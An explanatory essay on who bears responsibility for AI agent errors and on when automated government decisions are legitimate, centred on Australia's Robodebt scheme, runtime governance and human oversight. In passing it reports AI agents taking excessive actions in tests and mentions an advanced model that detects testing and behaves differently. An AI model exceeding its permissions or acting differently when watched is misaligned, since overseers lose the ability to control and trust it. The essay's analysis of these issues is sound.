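| The checker missed it at the rate its maker had published, and the retailer had no other safeguard | The deployer, here the retailer |
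| The payment never passed through the checker, or the checker was broken | Whoever was responsible for connecting and testing it, usually the deployer |

Most of the excessive actions in Yang and colleagues' tests would belong in the first row. The third row is easy to overlook. Anthropic published its classifier's 17% miss rate and said the classifier was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. A company that relied on the classifier alone for such work could hardly blame Anthropic for an ordinary miss. The company knew some mistakes would get through, so it should have had a way to find and correct them.

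Even when the supplier is at fault, the retailer may not recover much. OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms capped each company's liability at twelve months of fees, with exceptions (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026, *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*). If the retailer pays $2,000 a month under similar terms, it can recover at most $24,000, so the month-long fault that cost it $60,000 would leave it with a loss of at least $36,000. It might also need the supplier's logs to prove its case.

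Hua and colleagues propose that suppliers deposit money in advance to back specific promises, such as "the agent will never make a payment above the limit". A customer who suspects a violation files a claim, and an independent verifier checks it against a record that the supplier can't secretly alter. If the supplier fails to produce the record within three days, the customer wins the claim.

In tests on three benchmarks, the method detected violations in 63.6% of the runs that contained any. The detection rate rose to 79.8% when the agents recorded permissions in a standard form, although the method also raised false alarms in about 7% of cases. It works only for promises that a program can check, so a supplier could insure "no refund exceeds the price paid" but not "the agent treats customers fairly".

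The committee writes the retailer's rules, so it can't hold a supplier responsible for mistakes in them. If it adopted a rule to refuse every claim that mentions descaling, a perfect checker would enforce that rule every time, and the committee would have to answer for every refusal.

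## Do a system's actions stay legitimate while it runs?

If the retailer's committee made a rule to refuse every claim that mentions descaling, the rule would be wrong even if a perfect checker enforced it. Consumer law entitles those customers to their money, and the committee has no power to change that law, so nobody would have the right to make the rule, even though the agent would be following its rules by refusing the claims.

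The rule would lack legitimacy in the sense of rightfulness. More loosely, the word can also mean people's acceptance of the power someone has over them. The sociologist Max Weber studied this acceptance, which surveys can measure. He described it as a belief that those in charge have a right to give orders.

Rightful power and accepted power often differ. Customers may be happy with a fast refund agent that wrongly refuses some claims, and drivers may resent a parking fine that the council had every right to impose. Obedience is even weaker evidence that power is rightful, since someone who pays a debt may believe she owes it or may just be afraid of debt collectors.

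Unlike the retailer's customers, someone who depends on a state benefit can't go elsewhere. Writers on legitimacy therefore mostly have governments in mind, and they disagree about what makes an automated decision rightful.

### Authority passed down a chain

The political scientist Kaare Strøm describes parliamentary democracy as a chain of delegation. Voters choose a parliament, which chooses a government, whose ministers instruct civil servants. Each link answers to the one above it. On this view, a computer program is one more link, and its actions are legitimate as long as they stay within the mandate people gave it.

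The best argument for this view is that large governments couldn't work any other way. No minister can approve every pension, yet people don't generally think pensions lack authority for that reason. Australian social security law lets the head of the department use computer programs to make decisions, and treats those decisions as the official's own.

The chain also has a limit, because people can't pass on a power they never had. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that someone who acts on another's behalf binds that person only within the terms of the commission. But a commission such as "recover overpayments" can be vague enough to cover methods that no parliament discussed.

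### Reasons, and a chance to object

The legal scholar Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that automation bypasses two sets of safeguards. An American agency normally has to publish a draft and invite comments when it makes a rule, and give notice and a hearing when it applies a rule to one person. A programmer who turns policy into code can change the policy without public comment, and a person harmed by it may not get an explanation they can use to challenge the decision.

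Citron's main example was Colorado, where programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. She wanted such systems to record which rules produced each decision, and hearing officers to explain how much they had relied on the computer.

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that the powerful must explain their decisions to the political community as well as to the person affected, because members of the community must be able to tell whether the powerful are using their power properly. Explaining decisions to the community matters because someone who gets her own money back may stop asking questions, even if thousands of others are still paying.

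Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, combines the demand for accessible reasons with the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that nobody should have unchecked power to interfere in other people's lives. The test is whether those affected can challenge, review and override the decision, so a letter that gives reasons but no way to dispute them would fail.

### Authority at the moment of action

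A program can lose its legal authority even if its code stays the same. Suppose parliament raises the amount that people on a benefit may earn, starting on 1 July, and nobody updates the agency's software. The software will keep cutting payments to people who earn more than the old limit but less than the new one, which was lawful until 30 June but is now unlawful.

Writers on runtime governance want each consequential action to have valid authority at the time the system takes it. We already require this of police officers, who can't search a house with a warrant that expired yesterday. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) distinguishes checking a system's output from allowing the system to act only if it meets governance requirements. The paper draws on the organisational theorists James March and Johan Olsen's idea that legitimacy depends on how an organisation reached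 a decision and under what authority, as well as on what it decided.

Seck's system works through a case in separate, recorded steps, then decides whether the result can take effect or must wait for a person. He tested it on 11 appeals against refusals to authorise medical treatment. The system got ten right, while two common designs for AI agents got six and five. Those designs also let five or six wrong decisions through without alerting anyone, while Seck's let through none. Eleven cases can't show much about reliability. Seck also took the criteria for treatment as given, so the test couldn't show whether they were legitimate.

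### Rule by systems that nobody can follow

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher argues that even if a system is lawful, accurate and properly authorised, relying on it threatens the legitimacy of public decisions when no human can understand how it reaches its decisions.

Danaher models his argument on David Estlund's case against rule by experts. Estlund grants that some people know better than others how to govern, but denies that this gives them a right to do it. He replies to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Danaher thinks legitimate public decisions have to leave room for people to take part and to understand, and that systems beyond human comprehension reduce both. Societies could resist these systems or try to accommodate them, for example by having people review their output, but he doubts that either would work without putting other valuable things at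 risk. Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, treats Danaher's argument as the paradigm argument that rule by algorithm is illegitimate.

A system that nobody can follow is different from a central bank's economic models, which few citizens can follow. Some people do understand those models, and they argue about them in public where others can watch. Nobody can have that kind of argument about a system that no one can follow.

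Rost's comparison of different systems helps show where this worry applies. The owner of COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, keeps its method a trade secret. The program predicts only about as well as untrained volunteers, and a statistician who saw the method could assess it, so disclosure would fix much of the problem. Even full disclosure wouldn't fix the problem with an advanced AI model that can tell when someone is testing it and behaves differently. Rost rated all the cases himself and offers the pattern as a hypothesis, but secrecy and incomprehensibility do seem to need different remedies.

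### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2020 and demanded money from people who had received social security. Officials suspected that many recipients had under-reported their wages, and they checked tax records for discrepancies. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office held totals for much longer periods, so the scheme estimated fortnightly earnings by averaging those totals.

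Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims a benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights. She correctly reports no earnings for those fortnights. The program divides her A$26,000 in wages for the year by 26 to get A$1,000 a fortnight, then compares this with the zeros she reported.

If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned (a simplified version of the real rules), she appears to have received A$500 too much in each of the 13 fortnights, or A$6,500 in total. The department also added a 10% "recovery fee", which would bring the demand to A$7,150, even though she owes nothing.

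She could avoid the debt by proving what she had earned, sometimes years earlier. If she didn't reply, the department assumed the average was right. In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of people didn't respond. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, explains that before Robodebt, officials used data matching to pick out the most suspicious files, which a compliance officer then reviewed, often asking the recipient and the employer for more information. Robodebt dropped that inquiry and put the burden on the recipient.

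The robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The Australian Prime Minister's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, puts the number of victims above 500,000. Some people who received demands died by suicide, and the mothers of two of them gave evidence to the Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023.

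The scheme also failed to save money. The government had budgeted for savings of A$4.77 billion, but it recovered about A$406 million and spent about A$971 million running the scheme and then winding it back.

### What people in authority knew

The *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (Attorney-General's Department, 2023) describes how often people questioned the scheme. The Department of Human Services ran it, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for the law.

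| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 2014 | Lawyers at Social Services advise that averaging may be inconsistent with the law |
| March 2015 | A cabinet committee approves the scheme. The proposal doesn't mention averaging and promises "no change to how income is assessed" |
| July 2016 | The online system goes live |
| January to April 2017 | The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examines the scheme. Social Services first withholds the 2014 advice, then supplies it with a false explanation. The Ombudsman relies heavily on the department's assurance that the scheme is lawful |
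| March 2017 | Terry Carney, a tribunal member, rules that averages can't prove a debt. Human Services neither appeals nor stops averaging |
| August 2018 | A law firm sends Social Services draft advice on whether averaging is lawful. The department pays for it but never has it finalised |
| March 2019 | The Ombudsman drops a section on legality from a follow-up report, under pressure from the head of Human Services |
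| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, finds that the averaging breaks the law |
| November 2019 | The government stops raising debts solely from averages |

Carney's decision came 32 months before the averaging stopped, and hundreds like it followed. Kyrou reports that between 2016 and 2022 the tribunal questioned averaging in 431 decisions and accepted it in about 114. But the tribunal didn't publish decisions at this level, so a recipient preparing her case couldn't learn that others had won. In May 2018 a departmental adviser recommended against appealing one defeat because an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

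The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials had acted corruptly. One intentionally misled colleagues at Social Services while they prepared the cabinet proposal, and the other intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The commission cleared four other people. It didn't refer either official to prosecutors, because a criminal court couldn't use their key admissions.

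### Would a runtime check have stopped it?

Suppose Human Services had installed an excellent runtime checker in 2016. When the program proposes a debt of A$7,150, the checker confirms that this is the approved program and that it has a current authorisation from the head of the department. It then finds that the debt meets the department's policy, because the average exceeds the reported income and the recipient has had a letter and hasn't replied. It allows the debt and writes a complete record.

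Robodebt was mostly doing what its designers intended, so a checker built on their rules would have enforced the unlawful method hundreds of thousands of times. An auditor who tested whether the program followed policy could have rated it highly.

The checker would have blocked the A$7,150 demand under a different rule, such as "raise no debt without evidence of what the person earned in each fortnight". But the department that wanted to use averages would also have written the checker's rules, so somebody outside the department would have had to insist on this rule.

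Seck and other writers on runtime governance could answer that the authorisation should have lapsed. Approvals can depend on facts, which could include whether a tribunal has rejected the method. Under that design, Carney's decision in March 2017 would have suspended new averaged debts until the department won an appeal or changed its method.

This seems to be the most useful thing runtime enforcement could have added, but it would be hard to get right. Tribunal members disagreed with one another, and their decisions weren't binding in later cases. If any adverse decision could halt a national program, one eccentric ruling might stop payments that people need. A suspension that applied only to new debts would be safer, because a government can usually collect money a few months late, but recipients often can't wait that long for a refund.

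### How the other accounts fare

Under delegation theory, Robodebt had no legitimate authority from its first day, and that conclusion is right. The statute required officials to use fortnightly income, so neither the minister nor the cabinet could authorise a program to use something else.

But the chain of delegation didn't help anyone discover this while the scheme was running. A compliance officer who looked up the chain would have seen an approved budget measure and official procedures. The ministers at the top had a proposal that hid the averaging. Officers received their instructions, but the legal advice that should have stopped those instructions wasn't passed up the chain.

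Even when a system follows a rule that complies with the law, the law itself can be unjust. Parliament could have changed the law in 2015 to allow averaging, and delegation theory would then have given little ground for objection. But Human Services' analysis in 2014 found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts that staff calculated by hand. A statute requiring officials to collect debts that they know are probably wrong might be valid law, but it would be hard to justify to the people who had to pay.

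That supports the view that people must be able to get reasons and object. On paper, Robodebt's recipients could do so by asking for a review and going to the tribunal, and many won. But each win removed one person's debt and left the method in place for everyone else. The Royal Commission concluded that "the availability of individual recourse to review could make no impression" on a failure of this size.

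Citron's argument explains why, since the decision to use averages was a rule and people could challenge only its application to themselves. Lazar's point about the wider community also applies, because the public could not act on 431 unpublished decisions. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the tribunal's successor publish significant decisions, that departments make the rules behind automated decisions available to independent experts, and that a public body monitor and audit automated decisions.

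Kyrou, a judge, expected the new tribunal to do better, and thought that one like it would have confronted Robodebt by March 2017. Its president would have to publish important rulings and report patterns of error to ministers, and could send a test case to a senior panel. Kyrou may be too hopeful, because a government can still settle awkward cases before anyone rules on them. When Madeleine Masterton, a welfare recipient, challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, Human Services recalculated it within days, and the government then tried to avoid a ruling on income averaging.

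Danaher's argument fits Robodebt least well because the scheme's calculation, which divided annual income by 26, was easy to understand. Recipients found the process bewildering because the department explained it badly, and the results were also inaccurate. Danaher's worry would apply to a scheme in which an opaque AI model identified overpayments and was right 99% of the time.

Even then, the department could separate how it chooses a case from how it proves one. The model could suggest whose file to examine, and an official could demand money only if payslips showed an overpayment. The recipient could check the payslips without understanding the model, though she might still fairly ask why the model kept selecting people like her. This approach wouldn't work for decisions based on predictions that no existing record can confirm, such as a prediction that someone will commit a crime next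 year.

### When a human reviewer provides cover

Green surveyed 41 policies and found that people can't reliably oversee government algorithms. Green concludes that requiring human oversight therefore makes a flawed system look safe, helps the agency keep using it, and moves responsibility from the leaders who chose the system to the employees who operate it.

His clearest example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores when sentencing. The court worried about errors and bias, so it required written warnings and said a score must not determine the sentence. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

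Green thinks this reasoning is self-defeating. If a score may only support a sentence the judge would have chosen anyway, there is no reason to use it. But if it is supposed to improve sentences, it has to influence them, and then the judge's discretion doesn't remove the court's worries about the score. He would rather the court had asked whether COMPAS was good enough to use at all.

He finds the same pattern in Austria, where the public employment service used an algorithm to help decide what support to offer job seekers. The service praised the algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics pointed out its limits, the service called it a mere "second opinion" that a person would review.

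Robodebt supports the argument Green published the year before the Royal Commission reported. In early 2017, after weeks of public criticism, the minister for Human Services had staff carry out a manual step before the system calculated a debt from averages. The Royal Commission accepted that he partly wanted to improve the system, but found that he also wanted to repair its public image and avoid scrutiny of its basic features. The manual step could not make debts calculated from averages lawful, because the formula itself was unlawful. In the three financial years from July 2017, the scheme still used averaging in roughly 52% to 66% of its debt calculations.

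An oversight body's report can provide the same cover. For years, both departments defended the scheme by citing the Ombudsman's 2017 report, although they had misled him while he was preparing it. The scheme might have faced more pressure if he had published no report.

Green shows that courts and agencies use human oversight to justify algorithms, but his examples can't prove that they would have given up the algorithms without it. Some might have used them with no human involved. Rost reads *Loomis* more favourably, as evidence that courts can restrict a tool they distrust.

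### Do people accept a decision more readily if a human is involved?

Experiments should be able to detect whether human oversight reassures the public. Laszlo Horvath, Oliver James and colleagues (2023) showed people in the UK descriptions of AI systems for processing visas and parking permits. The systems varied in accuracy, cost, the amount of human involvement, whether applicants could appeal, and other features.

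More human involvement generally made a system more acceptable, though it had less effect on whether people thought the procedure was fair. For parking permits, people preferred a limited human role to one with wide discretion. Greater accuracy, a right to appeal and more transparency also raised acceptance.

The researchers found little evidence that human involvement made people more forgiving of inaccuracy. This partly counts against Green, because participants still cared about a system's faults when a person was involved. But adding a reviewer can also make an inaccurate system more acceptable, much as it can an accurate one. The participants had also been told how accurate each system was, whereas Robodebt's recipients had not.

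In an earlier experiment, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020) asked 572 people about decisions in the European Union. They tended to see decisions by an AI system alone as illegitimate. When politicians and the system decided together, people rated the process and its results about as highly as when politicians decided alone. But they thought citizens had more of a say when politicians decided alone.

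Another problem is deciding whose acceptance counts. In 2025 Mengchen Dong, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan published a study of whether 3,249 people in the US and UK would tolerate more errors in welfare decisions in return for speed. The public generally accepted a modest loss of accuracy, but benefit claimants were less willing to have AI make these decisions. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to make this trade, even when the researchers paid them for correct guesses.

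A government could therefore run an honest survey, find that most people support a fast but slightly careless system, and impose it on the minority who object. These studies all measure whether people accept a system, usually a hypothetical one, and averaging would have been unlawful even if everyone had approved of it.

### Ordinary bureaucracies do this too

A defender of automation might say that critics hold computers to a standard no government meets. Clerks make millions of decisions that no elected person approves. They apply rules they didn't write and may not understand, and their mistakes can ruin people's lives. Officials devised Robodebt, and their predecessors had sometimes averaged incomes by hand.

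This is a good answer to the view that every decision needs separate approval, but automation changes how much harm a bad rule can do before someone stops it.

Speed is the most obvious difference. Human Services used to investigate about 20,000 of these discrepancies a year. By late 2016 its system was sending about 20,000 letters a week. If a tribunal took three months to decide a case, the department would once have carried out about 5,000 more investigations in that time, but at the new rate it would have sent about 260,000 more letters.

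Scale also makes mistakes more uniform. If five clerks out of 100 misunderstand a rule, they get about 5% of the files wrong, and a supervisor may notice that they disagree with the other 95. A program with the same error gets every affected file wrong in the same way, and the mistake looks like policy because nobody in the office handles those files differently.

Discretion is harder to judge. Green, drawing on the political scientist Michael Lipsky, says teachers, police officers and social workers face conflicting demands to treat everyone alike by following rules and to respond to each person's circumstances. Prejudiced officials can use discretion to treat people worse, as some judges have when using risk scores, but it also allows a sensible official to phone an employer before accusing someone of owing A$7,150.

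People can object to their instructions, too. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer at Human Services, saw that the new process couldn't gather enough information to establish a debt. She told her managers in 2016 and emailed the head of the department in January 2017. The Royal Commission found that the head failed to engage with her concerns. Employees like her don't always stop an unlawful scheme, but they give an institution a chance to find out about it. A department that replaces them with software needs another way to find out when a rule is wrong.

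An AI agent could bring back some of the flexibility that Robodebt removed. It could read a letter about irregular shifts, ask the employer for payslips, and drop the case. But because the agent would weigh each person's evidence, a tribunal couldn't just examine one formula and reject it. To find out whether the agent treats similar people alike, the tribunal would have to compare many of its decisions, and the department would have to publish enough of them for outsiders to do the same.
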